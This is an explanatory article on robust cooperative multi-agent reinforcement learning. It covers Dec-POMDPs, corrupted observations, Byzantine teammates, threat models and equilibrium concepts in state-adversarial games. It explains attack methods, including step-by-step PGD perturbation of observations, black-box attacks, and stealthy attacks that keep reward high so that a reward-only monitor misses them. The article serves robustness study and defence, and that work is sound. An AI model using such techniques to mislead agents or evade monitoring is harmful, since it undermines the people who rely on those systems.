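# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with corrupted observations and Byzantine partners

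## Cooperating agents and what they observe

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot or of one drone in a swarm. Researchers usually train these teams in simulation, where every sensor works and every partner behaves as intended. After training, a sensor may be noisy or someone may manipulate it, and a partner may malfunction or come under an attacker's control. Robustness researchers study how much reward a team loses to such failures and how to train teams that lose less.

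Three robots share a corridor ten metres long, with landmarks at 0, 5 and 10 metres, and the team does well when a robot stands on each landmark. Robot A is at 2.0 metres, robot B at 2.2 and robot C at 9. The shortest plan sends A to 0, B to 5 and C to 10, and each robot can work this out from the positions without communicating. Between A and B, whichever is further left goes to 0. If B's sensor wrongly places A at 2.3 metres, B takes itself to be the leftmost robot and drives to 0. A, whose readings are all correct, drives there too. If the error persists, both arrive at 0 and no robot covers the landmark at 5. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a similar team, in which false observations send agents the wrong way and leave a landmark empty.

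Suppose instead that B's sensor works correctly, but an attacker has taken over its motors and steers it to 0. A observes the same thing in both cases.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP: several agents share one reward, and each acts on its own partial observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook that he revised in September 2026, builds it from these parts:

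- a set of n agents, numbered i = 1 to n;
- a set S of states, where a state s is the full, true condition of the world, and a distribution b₀ from which the first state comes;
- for each agent a set Aᵢ of actions, where one action from every agent makes up the joint action a;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which yields one number for the whole team at each step;
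- for each agent a set Oᵢ of observations, and an observation function O, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state it led to;
- a horizon (the number of steps in an episode) or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In the corridor, the reward could be minus the sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest robot. The team would then receive 0 per step for perfect cover and −5 after B's false reading, because the nearest robot to the middle landmark is five metres away. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a two-dimensional version of the task with a similar reward and adds a penalty for collisions, so B's mistake there would reduce the reward through both the uncovered landmark and the collision.

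An agent does not see the state, and its latest observation is often too little to act on, so it keeps a history hᵢ of its own past actions and observations. A policy πᵢ maps that history to an action, or to a probability for each action, and the joint policy π is the collection of all the agents' policies. Some authors define policies on the latest observation alone. Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse, although they do well in tasks with little hidden information to remember. When sensors are unreliable, an agent can use its history to compare a doubtful reading with earlier ones, but a false reading also stays in the history and can mislead the agent for many steps.

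The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value function V(h) is the expected return from joint history h onwards if the team follows π. The Q function Q(h, a) is the expected return if the team first takes joint action a and follows π only after that:

Q(h, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γV(h′) ]

Here the expectation is over the states possible given h, and h′ is the history with the new actions and observations added. A false observation changes h′ but not R or T, so the agent then acts on a history that the true state did not produce.

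In this model, O already accounts for ordinary sensor noise, but not for an observation adversary, which is a modelled attacker who replaces what an agent observes, within stated limits, without changing the true state. Han and colleagues point out that O is fixed in advance, whereas an adversary may know the true state and choose the false observation that most harms the agents' current policy. They prove that the problem becomes a Dec-POMDP again if the adversary's policy is also fixed, so the difficulty comes from the adversary's ability to respond to the agents.

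Even without an adversary, nobody can solve these problems exactly at a realistic size. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, one agent has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion, and a pair has the square of that number. In the worst case, the computation required grows doubly exponentially, so practitioners train neural networks to approximate good policies.

### Training together, acting alone

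Most of that training follows a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state, every agent's observations and the partners' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history, without the extra information that could have exposed B's bad reading.

Two common algorithms, MADDPG and MAPPO, train an explicit policy network (the actor) for each agent with the help of a second network (the critic), which estimates values and is needed only during training. Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic that takes in the whole team's observations and actions. The actor receives only its own agent's observation, and training shifts its action in the direction that the critic rates higher. MAPPO adapts proximal policy optimisation,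 a popular single-agent method, to teams. It also uses a central critic, but it clips the training objective so that moving an action's probability far from its old value brings no extra gain. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that, on four cooperative benchmarks, MAPPO with little tuning was competitive with methods that reuse stored experience.

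The other two algorithms learn Q functions and have no separate actor. VDN gives each agent its own Q function and trains the sum of these functions to match the team's Q function. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest value under its own function. QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent's own best action is then also its part of the best joint action, so the agents don't need the mixing network after training.

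That restriction prevents VDN and QMIX from exactly representing the team's values in the landmark task. Suppose two robots each choose a left or right landmark, with reward 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Under QMIX, if robot A's own function rates left at least as high as right, then the team's value for A going left must be at least as high as for A going right, whatever B does. But when B goes left, A should go right. The team can still succeed because each robot's function depends on what it has observed, and the observed positions can lead A to favor one landmark and B the other. Errors therefore do the most harm when they affect the readings that lead the robots to different landmarks.

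Amato describes MAPPO as still the most widely used method with a central critic, VDN as mostly a baseline, and MADDPG as no longer in wide use. Robustness researchers have kept MADDPG in their comparisons, and they have some reason to. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that MAPPO handled corrupted observations better and MADDPG handled disturbed actions better.

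As a shortcut, many implementations give the critic the true state instead of the agents' histories. Amato shows why this is unsound with a textbook problem in which agents must choose between two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can listen before opening one. Listening makes the agents more certain of the tiger's location but doesn't change the state, so a critic that receives only the state gives listening no credit. By the same logic, a team trained this way has little reason to learn to double-check a suspicious reading. A critic that receives both state and history avoids this bias.

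### Small changes to an observation

An error of 30 centimetres changed B's choice, and any error over 20 centimetres would have done the same. Any policy that picks between landmarks has a boundary where its choice changes, and close to that boundary a tiny change in the input is enough. Neural networks are also vulnerable to small changes spread across many inputs. A policy network uses the observation to compute a score for each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the gap between the best score and the runner-up depends on 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.05, each in the harmful direction, narrows the gap by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the gap by about 0.05.

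Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation for image classifiers in 2014. Deep networks are nonlinear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for the argument to apply. Ordinary training does not remove the problem, because in a clean simulator the network receives only observations that true states produce, and nothing in the reward discourages a steep response to other inputs.

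Researchers usually limit an attacker by bounding the norm of the perturbation, a measure of its size. The ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. The change (0.3, −0.4) has an ℓ₂ norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4, so a limit of 0.45 permits it under ℓ∞ but forbids it under ℓ₂.

The choice between ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ can determine whether an attacker misleads B. Suppose the attacker can alter B's reading of both positions, which are truly 2.0 for A and 2.2 for B, with a limit of 0.12 metres. Under ℓ∞, each reading may move by 0.12, to 2.12 and 2.08, and B turns the wrong way. Under ℓ₂, the limit applies to both shifts together, so the attacker can do no better than move each reading by about 0.085, to 2.085 and 2.115, and B still goes to the right landmark. The difference grows with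 the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a change within an ℓ∞ limit can be ten times as long as the same limit under ℓ₂ would allow, so robustness "at 0.1" may refer to very different attackers in different papers.

For a real network the attacker has to search for the harmful change, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works as follows:

1. Choose a quantity to push down, such as the score gap between the agent's present action and the runner-up.
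2. Start from the true observation or from a random point within the limit.
3. Compute the gradient of the gap with respect to the observation, while the network's weights stay as they are.
4. Take a small step against the gradient. Under ℓ∞, this means moving every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign.
5. If the total change now exceeds the limit, project it back: under ℓ∞ cut each entry to the limit, under ℓ₂ shrink the whole change to the permitted length.
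6. Repeat from step 3, and keep the most harmful observation found.

One large enough step would suffice against B's rule, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A network's gradient varies from point to point, so PGD takes repeated steps. The attacker needs access to the network's weights or to a good copy of the network. PGD can miss harmful changes, so an agent that withstands it may still be vulnerable. It also typically targets the current action, which may not be the best way to disrupt the whole episode. Li and colleagues therefore test both gradient attacks and attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

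### Where "Byzantine" comes from

The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger. Some are traitors, who may tell one general to attack and another to retreat. The generals stand for computers in a network, and a computer with a Byzantine fault may send anything, including different messages to different receivers, instead of simply stopping.

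If the generals can send only spoken messages, a traitor can misreport what he heard, so the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal. Coping with one traitor therefore takes at least four generals. With three, a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the order was "retreat", cannot tell which of them lied. The limit no longer applies if the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge.

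*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to teams with learned policies. Here, a Byzantine agent is a team member that may take any action or send any message, including the most harmful ones possible, and the others are not told which member it is. The task is harder in one respect than the generals' task, because they only had to agree, whereas A must still decide which landmark to cover while B misbehaves.

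### Test environments

Four simulated environments are common in this research:

- Particle worlds: agents move among landmarks on a continuous two-dimensional plane. Lowe and colleagues' landmark task belongs here.
- Level-Based Foraging: agents on a grid collect food, and a group can lift an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level.
- SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge: each agent controls one unit in a small battle from the strategy game StarCraft II.
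- Simulated traffic control: agents manage traffic on a road network, in the version that Li, Mao and colleagues use with data from real roads and episodes of about 1,000 steps.

SMAC has been a standard benchmark for years, but Amato calls it nearly fully observable. Its agents rely less on memory than the Dec-POMDP model allows for, so a team that is robust in SMAC may not be robust in tasks where agents must infer the state from many partial observations.

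## Specifying what can be corrupted, by whom and how much

A team can be robust only to particular failures, so anyone who builds or evaluates one must first specify which failures it must withstand. Security researchers call this specification a threat model. Threat models that sound alike can require opposite policies, even in a two-agent, single-step game.

In this game, the state is Left or Right, each with probability 0.5. Two agents each observe the state and choose a side without communicating. The team scores 1 if both agents choose the true side and 0 otherwise. One policy is for each agent to choose the side it observes. Another is for both agents to always choose Left. With clean observations, the first policy scores 1.0 on average and the second scores 0.5.

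### The choices in a threat model

Whoever writes a threat model has at least six things to settle:

- Target: a fault or attacker may alter an agent's observations, the messages between agents, an agent's actions, or the dynamics (the transition function T).
- Scope: the corruption may affect one agent, several or all of them.
- Attack budget: a number limits the corruption, such as the largest allowed change to an observation or the number of agents affected.
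- Timing: the corruption may occur during training or afterwards, and at every step or only at some.
- Knowledge: the attacker may know the true state and the agents' policies, or much less.
- Random or worst-case: the corruption may follow a fixed probability distribution, or an adversary may choose whatever does the most harm.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) orders the possible targets of an attack on a single agent within one time step. The attacker can change the true state s, then the observation o the agent receives, then the action a it chooses, and finally the reward. Each change must come from a permitted set, which can depend on what came earlier in the step: B(s) for the state, B(s, o) for the observation and B(s, o, a) for the action. An attacker who alters actions in this model therefore knows the state, the observation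 and the agent's chosen action before replacing it. A false reward matters only during training, because a trained policy no longer uses rewards to choose its actions.

Messages fit the same scheme. If an attacker alters a message in transit, the receiver gets a false observation. If the attacker has taken over the sender, the false message is one of the sender's actions. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) treats the attacker's problem as choosing which message to alter, which agent to target and when.

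When the dynamics change, the agents observe correctly and act as they intend, but the environment responds differently from the simulator. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, allow any transition function within a distance σ of the simulator's, separately for each state and joint action. They use total variation distance, under which σ = 0.1 lets a tenth of the probability move from one next state to another. Their example is a game between a fisherman and law enforcement, with a parameter that is 0.049 in one city and 0.051 in another. The equilibrium policies for the first city end with the fisherman losing his licence, and those for the second end with no punishment. The Left-Right game ends after one step, so only its observations and actions can be corrupted.

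### Three formal models

The simplest model of a bad sensor is a fixed observation distribution, the Dec-POMDP's observation function, written here as O(o | s). Suppose noise flips each agent's reading independently with probability 0.1. Both readings are then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is also the trusting team's expected score. For continuous readings, *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) draws the false reading from a normal distribution centred on the true one and cut off at two standard deviations, so the standard deviation sets both the typical error and the largest one.

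To model an observation adversary, Han and colleagues define an admissible perturbed set Pᵢ(s), the set of false states that the adversary may show agent i when the true state is s. In their experiments it contains every state within an ℓ∞ distance d of the true one. The set always includes s itself, so the adversary may also do nothing, and the worst-case value can never exceed clean performance. The adversary's policy χᵢ(ρ | s) is the probability of showing agent i the state ρ from that set. For a fixed team policy π, the worst-case value is

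min over χ of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here each agent acts on the ρ it is shown, while the rewards and the next state depend on the true s. Han and colleagues call this model a state-adversarial Markov game (SAMG). In the Left-Right game, if the admissible set is {Left, Right} for both agents in both states, the adversary shows both agents the false side, and the team that trusts its observations scores 0.

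A Byzantine agent needs no admissible set, because the attacker chooses its action directly. In the model of Li, Guo and colleagues, each agent has a hidden type θᵢ, which is 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if it is Byzantine, and which stays the same for the whole episode. The action that reaches the environment is

āᵢ = aᵢ if θᵢ = 0, and āᵢ drawn from π̂ᵢ(· | hᵢ, θ) if θᵢ = 1

where aᵢ is the action that the agent's own policy chose, π̂ᵢ is the attacker's policy, hᵢ is the agent's history and θ lists all the types. The attacker picks the Byzantine agent at the start, and Li, Guo and colleagues assume that there is only one per episode. If one agent in the Left-Right game is Byzantine, the attacker sends it to the wrong side and the team scores 0, whatever the other agent does.

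| What goes wrong | Trust the observations | Always go Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Noise flips each reading with probability 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| An adversary may flip both readings | 0 | 0.5 |
| An attacker controls one agent and knows the state | 0 | 0 |

### What robustness costs

The team that always goes Left scores 0.5 under every kind of observation corruption, because it never uses its observations. No policy can guarantee more, because the adversary can show both agents Left in both states, which makes the team behave identically in both. The probability that both agents go Left and the probability that both go Right add up to at most 1. Each outcome is correct in only one of two equally likely states, so the team scores at most 0.5.

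The team gives up half of its clean performance for this guarantee. The agents can compromise by sharing a random draw before the episode, so that they both trust their observations with probability q and otherwise both go Left. The team then scores 0.5 + 0.5q on clean observations and 0.5 − 0.5q against the adversary. At q = 0.6, it scores 0.8 and 0.2. The two scores add up to 1 for every q, and no other policy has a higher total, because the agents respond to a pair of readings in the same way whether the readings are true or the adversary has flipped both.

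The loss in clean performance is this large because each agent has only one reading. An agent that can compare a reading with earlier ones, or with a sensor that the adversary cannot reach, may lose less.

Random noise at 0.1 does not justify this loss in score, because the trusting team scores less than 0.5 only if each reading flips with probability above about 0.29. Which team does better also depends on how a tester combines results. With equal weight on clean, noisy and adversarial observations, the trusting team averages 0.60 and beats the team that always goes Left, but it loses if only the worst result counts. Li, Mao and colleagues define robustness as an expected return over a distribution of perturbations, whereas Han and colleagues use the minimum over adversaries.

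### Scope, budget and timing

In the Left-Right game, an adversary who can flip only one agent's reading does as much harm as one who can flip both, because the team needs both agents to be right. The number of agents matters more under random noise. If all n agents must choose the true side and each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, a trusting team scores 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.5 at seven agents. If the task instead requires only two of three agents to choose correctly, an adversary who can flip one reading cannot harm a trusting team, but one who can flip two reduces its score to 0.

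The SAMG's joint admissible set is the product P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s), so the adversaries may combine any errors that the individual sets permit. A designer can exempt a particular agent by allowing only the true state in its set, but cannot let the adversaries corrupt any agent's observation while limiting them to one agent at a time. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem with two budgets, m for the number of compromised agents and ε for the size of the change to each one's observation.

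A tester must then find the m agents whose corruption does the most harm. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker picks these agents at the start of an episode and gives each its own budget. The problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case. With 100 agents and m = 5, there are about 75 million possible groups, so a tester who tries only a few may miss the most damaging one.

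Budgets with the same value can also measure different things. Li, Mao and colleagues use ε = 0.1 when the corruption affects all agents and ε = 0.2 when it affects one, for both observations and actions. For observations, ε limits the size of the change. For actions, it is the share of control that the attacker gets, and the agent follows the mixed policy

επ̂ + (1 − ε)π

An observation limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change every reading slightly, whereas under an action limit of 0.1 the agent still follows its own policy 90% of the time. In the Left-Right game, an attacker with an action limit of 0.2 on one agent reduces the trusting team's score to 0.8, but an attacker who can flip that agent's reading reduces it to 0. Li, Mao and colleagues combine the two targets (observations and actions) and two scopes with three kinds of corruption (random, greedy and learned) to get 12 test conditions,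 and add changes to the environment as a thirteenth.

Trusting the observations can become worthwhile again if the adversary can interfere only some of the time. Suppose the agents play ten rounds, with a new state each time, and the adversary may interfere in only one. The team that trusts its observations then wins nine rounds, while the team that always goes Left wins five on average. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test environments, lets a tester apply disruptions at every step, once per episode or at chosen intervals. A designer should state such a limit only if something in the real system enforces it.

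An attacker present during training can falsify rewards, observations or actions and teach the agents a bad policy, which they will follow even after the corruption stops. Most of the attacks described here begin after training, when the policies no longer change.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers often assume a white-box attacker, who has the network weights that PGD needs. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe several weaker attackers. An attacker who can record both observations and actions can train an imitation of the agents' policies and attack the imitation instead. One who can read and alter observations but never sees the actions cannot build this imitation. The weakest attacker can add perturbations to observations without reading anything, like someone sending false signals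 to a GPS receiver, and knows only the number of agents, the length of their observations and the range of values.

An attacker with this little knowledge can still succeed if its scope is wide. Suppose it can replace both readings in the Left-Right game but never learns the true side. It always shows one agent Left and the other Right, so a team that trusts its readings never agrees and scores 0. If the attacker can replace only one reading, the team still scores 0.5. Andam and colleagues apply the same idea in their attacks, choosing perturbations that make the agents' views of the world disagree.

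An attacker who controls an agent may also know little. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) lets the attacker use the true state and the reward while training its policy in simulation. After deployment, the attacker has only the controlled agent's history, and it can neither alter the other agents' observations nor choose which agent to control. Because the attack requires less knowledge and control, it is easier to carry out on real robots. A guarantee is safer if it holds against an attacker who knows more, because details about a system can leak.

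Threat models also differ in the attacker's aim. Most assume that the attacker wants to minimise the team's reward, but McMahan and colleagues also allow one who wants the agent to follow a particular policy. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an attack succeeds if it raises a separate safety cost, and it is stealthy if the reward stays high, so an operator who monitors only the reward could miss it.

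### Adversaries that do not adapt

Han and colleagues turn a SAMG with a fixed adversary back into a Dec-POMDP by using the adversary's policy as the observation function, so O(o | s) = χ(o | s) for every admissible o and 0 for all others. The states, actions, transitions and rewards stay the same.

In the Left-Right game, an adversary who always flips both readings has the same effect as two miswired sensors. A team that trains on the flipped readings learns to go to the side it does not observe, and scores 1.0. The same team would score 0 on clean readings, so an adversary who can adapt would now leave the readings alone. Each policy has its own worst observation function, and no single Dec-POMDP covers them all. Han and colleagues demonstrate this in a repeated game that also has two agents and two states. A policy that earns 100 on clean observations earns 0 if the adversaries swap the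 states, and a policy with the opposite responses earns 0 if the adversaries leave the observations unchanged. Training against one unchanging adversary may therefore leave a team helpless against another.

The adversary who always flips both readings also satisfies a stricter condition. Its policy is a one-to-one relabelling, since every true state has its own false label and no two states share one. For this case, Han and colleagues prove that the SAMG becomes an ordinary Markov game, a model in which every agent sees the full state. They treat the label χ(s) as the new state and carry over the rewards and transitions:

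R′(χ(s), a) = R(s, a) and T′(χ(s), a, χ(s′)) = T(s, a, s′)

A one-to-one relabelling changes the names of the states but preserves all the agents' information. The proof requires that every agent see the same relabelling and that it never change. An adversary who shows Left in both states also has a fixed policy, but its labels are not one-to-one. The game is then a Dec-POMDP with useless observations, and the best possible score is 0.5.

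### Corrupted observations and Byzantine control

False observations do harm only through the actions they lead to. Li, Guo and colleagues use this to explain why their defence against Byzantine agents also helped against observation attacks. It also follows that corrupting one agent's observations is no stronger an attack than controlling that agent.

Take a team with fixed policies and an observation adversary who corrupts agent B alone. In state s, the adversary shows B the state ρ with probability χ(ρ | s), and B then takes action a with probability π(a | ρ). An attacker who controls B can use the policy

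π̂(a | s) = Σ χ(ρ | s) π(a | ρ), summed over the admissible ρ

B now takes every action with the same probability as before. The environment responds only to actions, so the rewards, next states and other agents' observations also follow the same distribution. If B's policy depends on its history, the attacker can run a copy of that policy, feed it the false observations and carry out the actions it produces. An attacker who controls B can therefore match any observation adversary, so the worst-case value under Byzantine control is no higher than under observation corruption.

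The reverse does not hold, because an agent with false observations can take only actions that its policy chooses for some admissible input. If the whole team always goes Left, no false observation can send B Right, and the team keeps its 0.5. An attacker who controls B can send it Right, which reduces the score to 0. Training against corrupted observations can produce a policy that chooses no harmful action on any admissible observation, but it cannot rule out those actions for an agent that no longer follows its policy.

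The comparison holds only if both adversaries corrupt the same agents. In the game with three agents where two correct choices are enough, a trusting team still scores 1.0 with one Byzantine member, but 0 if an adversary flips all three readings. The Byzantine attacker must also have full control whenever the observation adversary is active. The attacker with the action budget of 0.2 above lacked full control, so it did less harm than a flipped reading. If the agent sends messages, the attacker must control those too.

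Finally, the worst-case score against an attacker who controls an agent is guaranteed to be a lower bound for observation corruption only if that attacker knows at least as much as the observation adversary. Suppose B's sensor is right with probability 0.9, while A's is always right and A trusts it. An attacker who controls B but sees only B's reading can do no better than send B to the opposite side, and the team scores 0.1. An observation adversary who knows the true side can show B the false one every time, and a team that trusts its readings scores 0. In the published models, the adversary of Han and colleagues knows the true state, whereas the attacker of Li, Guo and colleagues acts on the controlled agent's history and the agents' types, so a worst-case value from the second model is not automatically a lower bound for the first.

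When the conditions hold, a guarantee for a fixed team with B under hostile control also covers any corruption of B's observations. The guarantee may be too weak to be useful. In the Left-Right game, for example, it is 0. This also does not mean that training against disturbed actions prepares a team for disturbed observations. Li, Mao and colleagues found that such robustness often fails to carry over.

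Although observation corruption is the weaker attack, it can be harder to defend against optimally. McMahan and colleagues show that, for a single agent, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute in general if the attacker can alter observations. Without observation attacks, they can efficiently compute the best defence among policies that depend only on the current state. If the attacker alters only actions, the agent still knows which state it is in. If the attacker alters observations, the agent may have to choose one action for several possible states, and the best action in one may be the worst in another.

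## Choosing what counts as a solution when observations are corrupted

In the Left-Right game, the team scores 1 only if both agents choose the true side. Against an adversary who can flip any reading, a team that always goes Left scores 1 when the true side is Left and 0 when it is Right, for an average of 0.5. A team that always goes Right has the opposite scores and the same average. A designer needs a rule for ranking such policies, but the usual rule for uncorrupted observations cannot rank these two.

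### One agent and one adversary

The standard model of a single agent that sees the true state is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In every finite MDP, a single policy that uses neither memory nor randomness achieves the highest possible value from every starting state. Designers can therefore call it optimal without deciding which starting states matter most.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). In true state s, an adversary picks a state ρ from the admissible perturbed set, and the agent chooses its action after seeing only ρ. The model covers natural sensor error as well as deliberate attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes the SA-MDP from the robust MDP, which is often what "robust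 reinforcement learning" refers to. In a robust MDP, the transition function is uncertain, but the agent knows which state it is in and can choose its action in each state separately. An SA-MDP agent that sees ρ must respond the same way in every state where the adversary can show it ρ.

### The full state-adversarial Markov game

The SAMG of Han and colleagues extends this model to a team. It keeps the states, actions, transitions, shared reward, discount factor and starting distribution b₀ of a Dec-POMDP, but replaces the observation function with an admissible set Pᵢ(s) and an adversary for each agent. The adversary's policy χᵢ(ρᵢ | s) depends on the true state, while the agent's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | ρᵢ) depends only on the state the adversary shows it.

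All agents and adversaries draw their choices independently, so the joint policies are products:

χ(ρ | s) = χ₁(ρ₁ | s) × … × χₙ(ρₙ | s)

π(a | ρ) = π₁(a₁ | ρ₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | ρₙ)

The value of starting in s is then

V(s; π, χ) = Σ χ(ρ | s) π(a | ρ) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′; π, χ) ]

where the outer sum runs over all joint false states ρ and joint actions a, and the inner one over next states s′.

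The SAMG is narrower than the Dec-POMDP because an agent sees the whole state when its adversary does nothing, and because agents have no memory of earlier observations.

### The worst adversary for a fixed team

Once the team's policy π is fixed, the adversaries face an ordinary MDP, and the team is part of its environment. Han and colleagues construct this MDP explicitly. Its states are the true states, and an action in state s is a joint false state ρ from the admissible set. Its rewards and transitions are

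R̂(s, ρ) = − Σ π(a | ρ) R(s, a)

T̂(s, ρ, s′) = Σ π(a | ρ) T(s, a, s′)

with both sums over joint actions a. A finite MDP has an optimal policy, so an optimal adversary exists against every fixed team. Against the team that trusts its readings in the Left-Right game, for example, the adversaries in state Left can show the agents Left and Left for a reward of −1, or any other pair for a reward of 0.

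The same adversary policy is optimal from every starting state. The worst-case value from s,

W(s; π) = min over χ of V(s; π, χ)

therefore never requires a different adversary for each s. The optimal adversary also needs no randomness. It assigns one false state to each agent in each true state, and each agent's adversary can carry out its part without talking to the others, because they all see the true state. A single attacker who controls every sensor is no stronger than n separate ones who have settled on this plan.

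In a small game, a tester can compute W exactly with standard algorithms for MDPs. In a large game, the adversary has too many actions for this. With ten agents and five admissible false states each, there are almost ten million joint false states for every true state. Testers therefore train the adversary by reinforcement learning, and if the trained adversary is not optimal, they overestimate the team's worst-case value.

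### No policy is best from every state

Han and colleagues adapt the definition of an optimal policy in an MDP by replacing the ordinary value with the worst-case value W. They call a policy π* state-robust totally optimal if W(s; π*) ≥ W(s; π) for every state s and every other policy π, and they prove that some SAMGs have no such policy.

The Left-Right game gives a short proof. It lasts one step, so γ can be 0, and the adversaries can show each agent either side.

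1. The team that always goes Left has a worst-case value of 1 from Left. The team that always goes Right has a worst-case value of 1 from Right.
2. A totally optimal policy must match both, so it needs a worst-case value of 1 from each state.
3. To guarantee 1 from Left, both agents must go Left with certainty whatever they see, because the adversaries can show them anything.
4. Both agents then also go Left when the true side is Right, and the team scores 0 there. No policy meets the requirement in step 2.

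This conflict can arise in any SAMG whose adversaries can show an agent a state other than the true one. The admissible set always contains the true state, so if an adversary can show ρ when the true state is s, an agent that sees ρ cannot rule out either s or ρ. This ambiguity reduces reward unless the same action is best in both states.

Han and colleagues prove the theorem with their repeated two-agent game, in which matching actions earn 1 in the first state and differing actions earn 1 in the second. The state stays the same when the actions differ and changes when they match. With γ = 0.99, agents that always choose different actions have a worst-case value of 0 from the first state and 100 from the second. If one agent instead chooses its action by a fair coin toss, the worst-case value is 50 from both states, so neither policy is at least as good as the other from both. None of the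 16 deterministic joint policies guarantees 50 from both states, so a team under observation attack may need to randomize, which an agent in an ordinary MDP never needs to do.

### Equilibrium is a poor substitute

Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Han and colleagues apply this to all 2n players, the agents and their adversaries. The policies (π*, χ*) form a robust total Nash equilibrium if, for every state s and every i,

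V(s; πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ, χ*) ≤ V(s; π*, χ*) ≤ V(s; π*, χᵢ, χ*₋ᵢ)

for all alternative policies πᵢ and χᵢ, where −i stands for everyone except i. The left inequality means that no agent can raise the value by changing alone. The right one means that no single adversary can lower it.

In ordinary Markov games, one can find an equilibrium for each state separately and combine the results into a single policy. Han and colleagues prove that a SAMG also has an equilibrium for each state, but the agents cannot in general combine these equilibria because they do not know which state they are in.

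The two-agent Left-Right game has an equilibrium from every state, but it is useless because the team scores 0. In this equilibrium, both agents trust their readings and both adversaries flip those readings. If one agent changes its policy, the other still chooses the wrong side, so the score stays at 0, and no adversary can lower it further.

To show that some SAMGs have no equilibrium, Han and colleagues change their repeated game so that the next state is the first if the agents' actions match and the second if they differ. The most a team can earn is 100, which requires always matching if it starts in the first state and always differing if it starts in the second. They conclude that the two requirements conflict and that no equilibrium exists.

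The argument leaves out random policies. If both agents choose each action with probability 0.5 whatever they observe, their actions match half the time, and the value is 50 from both states. Neither agent can change this alone, since any action it takes still matches the other's half the time. The adversaries have no influence because neither agent uses its observation. These policies therefore form an equilibrium, so this game does not prove the theorem.

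The theorem is still true, and it can be proved with a one-agent Left-Right game. The agent scores 1 for choosing the true side and 0 otherwise, and an adversary can show it either side. Suppose an equilibrium exists. When the true side is Left, the agent could switch to always going Left and score 1, so the equilibrium value must already be 1. The same argument applies when the true side is Right. But the adversary must also be unable to lower the value when the true side is Left, so the agent must go Left whichever side it is shown. It then scores 0 when the true side is Right, which is a contradiction, so no equilibrium exists. Adding a partner whose actions have no effect gives a two-agent example.

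Even when an equilibrium exists, the team may not be guaranteed its value. Consider a team of two agents that scores 1 if at least one of them chooses the true side. If both agents trust their readings and both adversaries do nothing, the team scores 1 from both states. This is an equilibrium because no agent can improve on 1 and an adversary who flips one reading alone does no harm. But if both adversaries flip their readings together, the team scores 0. A team that always sends one agent Left and the other Right is better, because it scores 1 whatever the adversaries do. The definition of equilibrium does not favour this team, because it considers a change by only one agent or adversary at a time.

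### The robust agent policy

Han and colleagues instead weight each starting state by its probability. A robust agent policy is one that achieves

max over π of Σ b₀(s) W(s; π)

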